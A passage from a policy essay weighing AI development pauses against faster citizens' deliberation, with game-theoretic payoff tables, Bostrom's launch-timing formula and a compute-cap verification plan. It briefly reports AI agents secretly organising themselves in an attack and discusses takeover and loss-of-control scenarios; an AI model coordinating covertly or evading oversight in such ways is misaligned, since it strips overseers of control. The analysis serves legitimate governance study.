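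A company that uses a model for its own AI research can stop at any time, but its researchers will remember what the model helped them discover. The model's successor may already exist, and may have inherited any hidden flaws. Waiting can be worthwhile here because testers can examine the model before anyone puts it to work. This case supports Amodei's waiting period more strongly than it supports a general delay in releasing products.

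A citizens' panel could review most changes to a model's behaviour rules after they are made, in time for the next revision. The exceptions are changes that permit something with irreversible effects. If a company let its model answer detailed questions about making viruses, people would still know the answers even if the company reversed the change the next day.

**Mass adoption.** A country can come to depend on AI gradually, without any single decision to do so. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of ChatGPT in secondary schools, which may be impossible to roll back even if it turns out to harm learning. Any one school could ban it, but by then teachers might have rewritten their courses, pupils might struggle to write without it, and parents might fear that their children would fall behind those at other schools.

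People probably also have to learn through use in schools. Gans suggests that generative AI could demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, yet in the longer run give them new and more personal ways to learn. A short laboratory test might detect only the first effect and keep a useful tool out of schools. It would be better to let some schools adopt it and compare them over several years with similar schools that don't. The schools without it would also keep the teachers and materials needed to go back if necessary.

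### Uncertainty about whether people can go back

Critics of the proposal can fairly object that people often learn whether a decision was reversible only when they try to reverse it. If an attempt to withdraw a harmful model might fail in the two-period example, releasing the model now is worth more than waiting to learn whether it is harmful if the attempt has a better than one-in-three chance of success. The required chance rises with the size of the loss. If the loss were 1,500, the attempt would have to succeed more than 93% of the time.

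A company that wants to release a model has an incentive to call the release reversible. A regulator could ask for evidence, for example by requiring the company to switch the model off for a day and show that hospitals and other important customers can manage without it. This drill would test technical reversibility well and economic reversibility fairly well. It would show little about whether a permanent withdrawal is politically feasible, because people tolerate a one-day shutdown more readily.

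Collingridge's work suggests some warning signs that can be spotted without a drill. According to Genus and Stirling, he found that technologies are hard to correct when they have long lead times, come in large units, need a lot of capital and depend on specialised infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power and the American space shuttle. Data centres for frontier AI have all four features. The software that runs on them may be easy to change, but the investment behind it gives companies and their lenders strong reasons to keep it in use.

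### Small steps that add up

Companies can also reach an irreversible position through steps that each look harmless. Charles Lindblom, a political scientist who influenced Collingridge, favoured small changes because people can correct them along the way. But Genus and Stirling note that small changes can have large cumulative effects. If each of 20 AI releases has an independent 5% chance of creating a dependence that people can't undo, the chance that at least one will is about 64%. A regulator who reviewed each release separately might still approve them all.

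The remedy is to limit the total as well as each step. A government might let any school adopt an AI tutor until a fifth of schools had done so, then require a public review and allow no more adoptions until it was over. A citizens' assembly could choose the fraction in advance. The fraction would be partly a guess, since nobody knows at what point it would become too hard for schools to go back, but a review held too early would do much less harm than one held too late.

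This objection is harder to answer for frontier models themselves. Each new model may be only a little more capable than the last, and a company can withdraw any of them. But competitors learn from each release, and customers come to expect the next. No single release makes the process irreversible, so a test applied only to individual decisions would never slow it down.

### Options that delay closes

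Waiting can also have irreversible effects. Collingridge called time a "powerful closer of options", and Croy argues that simply keeping as many options open as possible makes no sense, because every decision closes some and opens others. A patient who dies before a new drug arrives has lost every option. A cautious company that waits may also lose its researchers to a rival that doesn't, and so lose its influence over how others build AI.

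The two-period example can include the chance that waiting destroys the option to release the model at all, perhaps because the company runs out of money. If that chance is *c*, waiting is worth 9 × (1 − *c*), which is more than the 4 from an irreversible release as long as *c* is below 5/9, or about 56%. If waiting had a smaller initial advantage, *c* would have to be much lower.

Some delays fail to keep options open because they stop the wrong activity. Gans warns that by the time a harm is discovered, developers may have invested so much in one AI design that they can't easily switch to a safer one. Something similar happened with nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of reactors more than safety or efficiency did. A government that delayed the release of models but let companies keep spending everything on one design would lose options during the delay. Gans proposes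 that governments fund research into designs the market neglects, which would keep more options open without delaying anyone.

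## The costs of waiting and the costs of deciding in haste

The value of keeping options open can justify a delay, but only if people have some idea of what they lose by waiting. Opponents of delay point to cures that arrive later, careful companies that lose their lead, and pauses that might never end. Critics of haste point to bad rules that nobody repeals and quick consultations that mostly serve the people who run them.

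### "Pause to do what?"

On 3 September 2026, Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. He cited Dwarkesh Patel, an AI podcaster who had described how the agents in the Hugging Face attack secretly organised themselves. Patel replied that pausing now would make an AI takeover more likely, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). He asked "Pause to do what?" and wrote that anyone who wants a pause should have a clear reason for it. He would support a pause to ensure that the AIs about to start an intelligence explosion were well monitored, robustly aligned and able to align their successors.

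*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes the ability to restrain AI development from progress in safety and the ability to evaluate risk. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.) Restraint alone improves neither safety nor the ability to evaluate risk. A good reply to Patel's question therefore has to say what work people should do during the pause and how to tell when they have finished.

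Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave such a reply on Patel's podcast in November. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can secure their models' weights and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Mowshowitz says in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that the pause would also last until alignment was ready. The security condition is more definite than the alignment condition, because a company can hire hackers to test its security.

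Lifland would use the time to negotiate with China. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) challenges waiting for a better moment to pause, because by the time AI reached human level, more businesses would depend on it and governments might have only weeks to act.

None of these replies gives the public anything to do. A democratic reply would be to pause so that a citizens' assembly can decide how much risk is acceptable, and to end the pause on a fixed date after the regulator has responded. A later debate on Patel's podcast had the subtitle "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." That lack of understanding could be a reason to pause later, or to spend the pause helping people learn.

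### Bostrom's timing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to calculate how long it is worth delaying superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

In the simplest version of the model, people launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching now lengthens the average life if

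(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below 97%. If success would give people only 20 extra years, the limit falls to 33%.

The next version lets people wait while researchers make the technology safer. The probability of catastrophe starts at *p* and falls by a fraction *g* each year. The best time to launch, in years from now, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

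Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). In this model, people should launch immediately if the number in square brackets is 1 or less. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, they should wait about eight months, when the risk would still be nearly 19%. After that, ordinary deaths during the wait would outweigh the lives that further safety work could be expected to save.

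The answer depends a good deal on the assumptions. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates these waiting times for a risk that falls by 10% a year, and each row adds an assumption to those in the row above.

| Assumptions | Best wait if the initial risk is 20% | Best wait if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years count for less, at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
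| Life after a successful launch is also twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| Each extra year of life also adds less than the last | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

In the basic version of the model, with a 50% initial risk, the best wait is short or zero when safety work is either very slow or very fast. If risk falls by only 1% a year, launching immediately is best because waiting achieves too little. If it falls by 90% a year, the best wait is only 1.7 years because researchers finish most of the work quickly.

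The assumed 1,400-year lifespan affects the result more than anything in the table. If success would raise life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the same formula gives a wait of nearly eleven years instead of eight months. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would soon end ageing can therefore accept Bostrom's mathematics and still favour a long delay.

A more elaborate version separates the time before AI reaches human-level general ability from any pause between that point and full deployment. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after that point, when researchers can study the actual system. The best plan is often to develop AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If testers can learn how dangerous the system is, the best launch date depends on the test results. This works only if the people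 in charge let those results change their decision.

A pause of that kind might be long enough for a full citizens' assembly, whose members would have a real system to discuss. Bostrom doesn't propose one, but the paper shows why it would matter who took part. Old, sick or poor people have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain, while young and comfortable people lose less by waiting. An assembly that met over several weekends would struggle to include the seriously ill.

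Bostrom stresses that the model doesn't support any particular policy by itself. It assumes people can simply choose the launch date, and counts only the interests of people already alive.

### Chips that pile up during a pause

Patel also warned that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating during a global halt. Bostrom says that if hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could advance explosively when the pause ends, which would be riskier than steady progress. People would also have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems.

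Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every year. After a three-year pause, a company could train its next model with eight times as much computing power as its last. Without the pause, it could have built and studied models at two and four times the original amount first. After a six-month pause, it would have only about 1.4 times as much, so this is mainly an argument against long pauses.

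Governments could reduce the jump by limiting new data centres during the pause, or by raising the permitted amount of computing power in steps afterwards. Either would make the pause more expensive and harder to enforce. Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, and a pause that seemed pointless could make people less willing to accept another. Cambridge halted recombinant DNA experiments in 1976, soon after the scientists' own pause had ended, which is slight evidence against this last concern.

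### Grace and the fear of a lasting ban

Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that people worry far too much about slowing AI down by mistake. She calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulation, and says badly designed rules will often just slow AI more than anyone intended. She also thinks a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about something so valuable. She compares those who fear a lasting ban to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

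*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) takes the opposite view. Its pseudonymous writer considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The writer argues that recent progress has depended on huge investment, and that if a pause scared investors away, only the slow general improvement of chips would remain to drive progress.

Bostrom's lifespans show how much depends on the chance of a permanent ban. Suppose a halt would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, and ignore deaths during the halt. An immediate launch gives the average person 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 more years. If *c* is the chance that the halt never ends, halting gives

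(1 − *c*) × 1,260 + *c* × 40.

The halt is better if *c* is below about 11%. Grace would presumably put *c* well below that, and wolajacy well above it.

Grace is more convincing on whether a halt would be permanent. Even on wolajacy's account, chips would keep improving, so an "AI winter" might be long but need not last for ever. The fear of such a winter also partly conflicts with the argument about accumulating chips, since frightened investors would stop paying for data centres. The Swiss moratorium on GM crops has lasted, but Swiss shoppers can buy imported GM food. In *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026), the New Zealand AI researcher Andrew Lensen says the agreement to protect the ozone layer succeeded when there was a clear alternative and action cost much less. A cure for ageing has no substitute, so people would keep pressing for an end to the halt.

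Bostrom suggests that a halt could drag on because people might say "not today" each time the launch date arrived. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he is more worried about an international body with broad control over the timing.

Grace is less convincing on the harm that too much regulation could do. Roughly 62 million people die each year, and if Bostrom is right about what superintelligence could do, each year of needless delay could mean failing to save most of them. Badly designed rules can also do worse than slow AI down, for example by driving its development into secret programmes.

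### Who gains from a delay

If only the careful companies pause, less careful ones may catch up. Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that AI companies need a lead and some market power to afford costly precautions, and would take more risks if their rivals caught up. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the article, though Decker says his views are independent of the company.

A pause that binds everyone would avoid that problem but could leave power with the companies that already hold it. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) accepts that the leading companies may sincerely want to slow down but points out that extra time would also help them strategically. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Amodei compares outside monitoring of AI companies to banking regulation,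 but Karpf replies that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

Whether a delay entrenches these companies depends on what it restricts. Under a ban on new training, they could keep selling their existing models while smaller rivals were unable to catch up. A cap on the computing power the largest companies use for research would instead make it easier for rivals to catch up.

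### Decisions made in haste

Hurrying can do more harm when a rule is hard to change. Suppose a ten-week citizens' panel has a 30% chance of producing a bad rule, and a 59-week assembly has a 20% chance. Choosing the assembly leaves the country without a rule for about 11 more months. If repealing a bad rule takes two years, the assembly reduces the average time spent under a bad rule by only 2.4 months. If repeal takes ten years, the reduction is 12 months, so the assembly is slightly better, provided that a bad rule does as much harm as no rule. A legislature in a hurry should therefore give its rule an expiry date.

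A bad rule can also waste effort. Bostrom fears "safety theater", in which companies fill in forms instead of reducing real risks. A panel that had heard from experts for only a few hours would be more likely to recommend such a rule, because it would sound reasonable and members would have had little time to ask what it would achieve.

A government with no time to build its own system may also have to borrow one, such as the company chatbots in Landemore's fastest tier. The companies could get a favourable result without falsifying anything, by asking people which safeguards they wanted on a new model but not whether they wanted the model.

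After a quick consultation, people who object later may hear that the public has already had its say. This can leave them worse off than if there had been no consultation, because a company that never asked anyone cannot claim consent. Organisers could publish a list of the questions they did not ask and say when the public will be able to reconsider its answer.

Deciding quickly saves little public money. Climate Assembly UK had a budget of £520,000, which is about £4,800 for each of its 108 members but less than a penny per person in Britain. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, which began in 2019, had 150 members and an initial budget of about €5.4 million, or €36,000 per member. Online consultation is far cheaper. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to the British water review for £240, about half a penny each. Adding 22 hours of expert checking at, say, £50 an hour would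 bring this to under three pence, excluding the cost of running the consultation. But the respondents only sent in comments, whereas Climate Assembly UK's members spent parts of 15 days learning and discussing.

Limited attention restricts how many citizens' assemblies can be held. Climate Assembly UK sent 30,000 letters to recruit its members. At that rate, separate assemblies for 20 AI models would need about 600,000 letters, and the same few campaign groups and academics would have to check 20 briefings. It would be better to hold one assembly on a question that covers many releases.

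### Facts, probabilities and future people

Researchers could settle some of these disagreements by gathering evidence. They could ask investors whether they would keep paying for data centres during a two-year pause, and hire hackers to test how long a company takes to secure its model weights. They could also compare the rules that short and long assemblies write.

Disagreements about the probability of catastrophe are harder to settle. Christiano puts the chance of a superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year at one in three if nobody slows down, while Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. But people don't always need to agree on a number. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) reports that Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo at over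 50%. Both think either figure is high enough that society needs a serious plan.

Even perfect forecasts would not settle how to weigh people alive now against those not yet born. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay is eight months if the risk from launching superintelligence starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. With the same launch risk, someone who cares only about whether humanity survives should wait about 29 years, if they think the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year until superintelligence arrives. By then, the launch risk would be below 1%. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best on such a view. A citizens' assembly could discuss how much future people should count, although its members would all be people alive now.

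## Which is harder to coordinate, slower AI or faster deliberation?

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends partly on who else delays. Slowing frontier AI therefore requires agreement among a few companies and, in practice, between the United States and China. Any one of these rivals can undermine a slowdown. Faster deliberation is easier to begin, since a city can convene a citizens' panel without asking its neighbours. But the panel's conclusions have to pass through several other institutions before they reach anyone who can hold back a model.

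### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Landemore and Tang think it is closer to a stag hunt. In Jean-Jacques Rousseau's parable, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have the stag, so one leaves only after losing faith in the others. In AI, the stag is development slow enough for people to make the technology safe, and the hare is the lead that a company or country could take by racing alone.

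Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pace or race without knowing what the other will do. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A is sure that B will pace, pacing brings A 4 and racing only 3. If A is sure that B will race, pacing brings 0 and racing 2. When A is unsure, let *p* be the probability that B paces. Pacing is then worth 4*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing pays if

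4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* > 2/3.

A developer who thinks its rival is 60% likely to pace will therefore race, even though both of them would rather pace together.

If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from pacing for any *p*. A does better by racing even if it is certain that B will pace, so the game is now a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement is therefore about whether winning alone is worth more than a shared slowdown.

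*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that racing to build superintelligence is not in a country's own interest. In one of its examples, the United States believes there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't. It considers losing control of the AI as bad as China gaining a decisive military advantage. Ignoring any benefits, the United States should then build superintelligence only if doing so carries less than a 20% chance of an equally bad outcome. An American official who cares only about national security could accept this reasoning.

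*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defends the more pessimistic view. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, multiplied by a number for the intensity of the rivalry. On this measure, a country that pauses while its rival continues always becomes less secure. The paper's reason for using it is that defeat by a stronger opponent is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI is a future one. Some governments may well think this way. But the formula has no term for a disaster that strikes both countries, and a government that feared one would have different payoffs.

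Adding players makes a stag hunt harder to coordinate. If one racer is enough to ruin a slowdown by four companies, slowing down makes sense for each company only if there is a better than two-in-three chance that the other three will all do the same. If those three decide independently, each must be about 87% likely to slow down.

Inspection makes slower AI easier to coordinate. Suppose inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a lone racer early enough for the other developer to resume racing and lose nothing, so that both end up with 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing against a developer who paces is then worth 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d* = 5 − 3*d*. If *d* is above one third, that is less than the 4 each gets when both pace, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If inspectors caught half of lone racers in time, each developer would again need to think the other more than two-thirds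 likely to pace for pacing to be the better choice.

The inspectors have to be quick, however. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that can each pause or secretly advance, and treats a late breakout as permanent, so finding it afterwards does not help. It also points out that a country's gain from cooperation limits how much expense and intrusion it will accept for verification. In the example above, that gain is 4 − 2 = 2. A country that expected to win the race might value racing at 3.5, which would reduce the gain to 0.5, and it would then accept only a quarter as much.

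### What the companies have agreed

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. These endorsements are weaker evidence that the labs are willing to slow down than they seem. Players in a prisoner's dilemma also want everyone else to slow down, so a company that intended to race would have said much the same.

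The companies' actions are better evidence. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit outside evaluators, with offices, access badges and company laptops. A company planning to cheat would be unlikely to want them there. On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. But Anthropic waits only 14 days before using a new model for AI research, partly because of its competitors. It may be keeping the wait short because, like a wary player in a stag hunt, it doesn't trust the others to cooperate, or because it never meant to give up much.

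How much a company gains by moving first probably depends on the decision. If a swarm of AI agents took over the internet, the company that built them would suffer along with everyone else, so it would gain little by building them first. But a company that is first to release a better office assistant takes its rivals' customers and does itself no harm. The companies could therefore sincerely want a joint limit on self-improving AI and still race one another to release products.

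The accord that leading AI companies signed on 29 September does not limit how fast they develop AI. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk signed it with President Trump at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to test them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would watch over it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies were already doing some of what they promised.

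The accord could still help with a later slowdown. Auditors who know a company's internal controls would find it easier to check a limit on research, and according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. But the companies choose how to carry out the steps, and a rival has no obvious way to tell whether an auditor was thorough.

### "Agree not to build it"

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March and still chairs the president's council of science advisers, thinks AI companies don't need the government's help to slow down. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he accused companies that wanted an antitrust exemption of trying to form a cartel. He also opposed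 any approval process that would replace product liability, and questioned whether the evaluator METR was independent.

Sacks is right that each company can slow itself down, and Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. But in the stag hunt, a company that paces itself while the other races gets 0, the worst result. An agreement would help, as Sacks's own wording suggests, but antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. Without an exemption, or at least clear government advice on what they may agree to, cautious companies have a reason to avoid any promise that depends on a rival's.

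His preference for liability is more promising. If a lone racer expected to pay damages worth more than 1, its payoff would fall from 5 to below 4, turning the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without any agreement between competitors. From 9 December, European Union rules will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so someone harmed by a defect will not have to prove that the maker was careless. But courts award damages after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale Amodei fears. Liability should therefore do more to discourage ordinary careless releases than to reduce the risks behind most calls for a slowdown.

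### The United States and China

Landemore and Tang see the race between AI companies as part of the race between the United States and China. "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument that American companies and officials use against binding rules, so ending the international race would remove the best excuse for the domestic one. The companies would still compete for customers and investors, but Congress would find it easier to restrain them.

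Trump's public statements fit the prisoner's dilemma. On the day of the accord, he described a contest with one winner and no second place, a view that places a very high value on winning alone. Asked about cooperating with China, he said "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading". A country that expects to win also gains less from a joint slowdown than one that expects to lose.

China's payoffs are harder to judge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If that is right, China's leaders may see a stag hunt, but they have little reason to trust the other players. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, China called the American companies' proposal a "Cold War tactic". It presumably suspected that the companies wanted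 to protect their lead.

One country with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma is enough to prevent a slowdown. If the United States would race whatever China did, China would get 0 by pacing and 2 by racing, so it would race too, even if it would much rather both countries paced. American officials could then cite China's racing as proof that it had always wanted to win.

These payoffs depend partly on beliefs, which can change. An American president who became convinced that nobody could control superintelligence would no longer value winning at 5. A serious accident or good evidence from the outside evaluators might convince a president of this.

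After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the US and Chinese governments announced two modest agreements, a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the visit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups it set up. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for the technology, but the Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called it AI.

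On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition. His remark helps explain why they could agree. A machine that might start a war by itself endangers the country that owns it, so neither side gains much by being the only one to build it. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

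Amodei thinks the easiest international agreement to reach would ban a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thinks it would be harder to agree that every country tests its models before release, and harder still to set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The military understanding is close to the easiest kind of agreement, and exchanging test methods is a small step towards an agreement on testing. Neither government has publicly proposed a speed limit to the other.

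Rivalry also continued during the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes Trump telling Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". But a slowdown might have to continue after both men leave office.

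### A draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed plan for verifying a slowdown comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could proceed safely, which might take decades. People would keep using existing AI in the meantime.

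The plan limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed freely |

The plan's upper limit is strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times as many as the plan would permit.

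Verification relies on the fact that frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.
2. The coalition tracks new chips from the few factories that can make them.
3. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, keeps it in a monitored building. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
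4. Inspectors have continuing physical access to the chips and check that people are running existing models, not training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some of the inspections.

The limit of 16 chips makes large-scale cheating difficult. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a hidden group of 16 would need about four years to reach the upper training limit. But it would reach the lower limit in about two weeks, so inspectors could miss many small training runs.

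Better algorithms are a bigger weakness, because they let developers train stronger models with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research too. Inspectors can count chips in a building much more easily than they can tell what a few researchers are working on. Scher and colleagues believed their plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in late 2025, but warned that progress in AI could make it less effective. They also accepted that the political will for it did not exist.

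The plan would require the most from the United States, which is ahead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would give up the American lead and that inspections might leak sensitive information, both of which Trump would probably find unacceptable. But they also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If the United States and China both paused, without enforcement elsewhere, it would probably take a couple of years for someone else to catch up.

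### Building deliberation from the bottom up

Starting a citizens' assembly doesn't require an inspector. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI, which published its recommendations in July 2026, wants local discussions to feed into the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and other interested groups. In September it held workshops online and in San Francisco and Washington to design a toolkit that any community could use to run an assembly on AI.

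The campaign's home page lists about 30 supporters, including universities, charities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, but no frontier AI companies. They can run assemblies without these companies' help, but they can't make the companies act on the results.

The Global Citizens' Assembly has run into the same difficulty. Its organisers launched it in New York in September 2024 with the backing of Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others, and Patel and Wilson wrote that it planned to start deliberating on AI in early 2026. They do not name the United States or China among its backers. Its planned next steps included "institutional docking", which means connecting the assembly to bodies that can act on its decisions.

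Suppose a panel can affect a model's release only if five things happen: the company gives notice, somebody pays for the panel, the organisers recruit it in time, the regulator agrees to wait, and the regulator acts on the advice. If each is 80% likely and they are independent, the chance that all five happen is about 33%. But a failed attempt does little harm. If ten cities each made a similar, independent attempt to influence their own use of AI, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 98%, and the others could copy it. A failed slowdown is much harder to repeat, because a country that slowed down while its rival kept going may have lost its position for good.

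| | Slower frontier AI | Faster deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must agree** | The leading companies, the United States and China, and eventually every country with enough chips | One city, agency or company to begin, but also a company or regulator willing to wait if the result is to affect a release |
| **Who can block it** | Any serious rival | Whoever receives the conclusions, by ignoring them |
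| **What others must verify** | That nobody is secretly training a stronger model or doing forbidden research | That selection and evidence were fair, and that officials replied as promised |
| **What happens if one party drops out** | The others may have to start racing again | The others carry on |

Faster deliberation is clearly easier to coordinate when a city or school system controls the decision. Most of that advantage disappears when the decision is about releasing a frontier model. The companies and governments that would have to agree to a slowdown would also have to agree to wait for a panel to deliberate, and they have the same reasons to refuse both.

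### Why each proposal needs the other

Supporters of slower AI have a practical interest in faster collective decisions, because a slowdown has to begin with a decision and could fail if that decision takes too long. Each month that governments spend negotiating, developers can do more with a given number of chips, which makes inspectors' work harder. Climate Assembly UK and the official response to it took 116 weeks. If the United States needed that long to decide whether to seek an agreement with China, the limits in Scher and colleagues' plan might be out of date before talks began.

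A president could decide within a day, but the next president could reverse the decision just as quickly, and other governments know it. A commitment that Congress passed after public deliberation would be harder to abandon. That could make a rival more confident that the United States would keep pacing, which matters because in a stag hunt each side does best by cooperating only if the other cooperates too. The effect would be weaker if China's leaders doubted that American voters had much influence on the policy.

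Faster deliberation still requires somebody to wait for its result. Cutting an assembly from 59 weeks to ten achieves nothing if the company releases its model regardless of what the members say. The six months that an American pause might gain would be long enough for a citizens' panel but not a full assembly, while a pause of a couple of years by both countries would allow either.

A company could promise to hold a model for up to twelve weeks while a panel studied a single question, and to publish a reply to the panel before releasing the model. In return, the organisers would promise to report within ten weeks, and if they were late, the company could go ahead with the release. Panel members would know that the company was waiting for their report. Twelve weeks is less than half of the estimated American lead over China, but a company's American rivals may be much closer behind. It would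 therefore be safer for all the leading companies to adopt the rule together, perhaps through the standards body they are building. They would need to be sure that antitrust law allowed it.

Governments could do something similar with dates they already know. The White House announced the dialogue with China on 25 September, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Neither government appears to have asked for a citizens' panel, but a ten-week panel on what the United States should offer China could have started on the day of the announcement and reported on 4 December, in time for the meeting.
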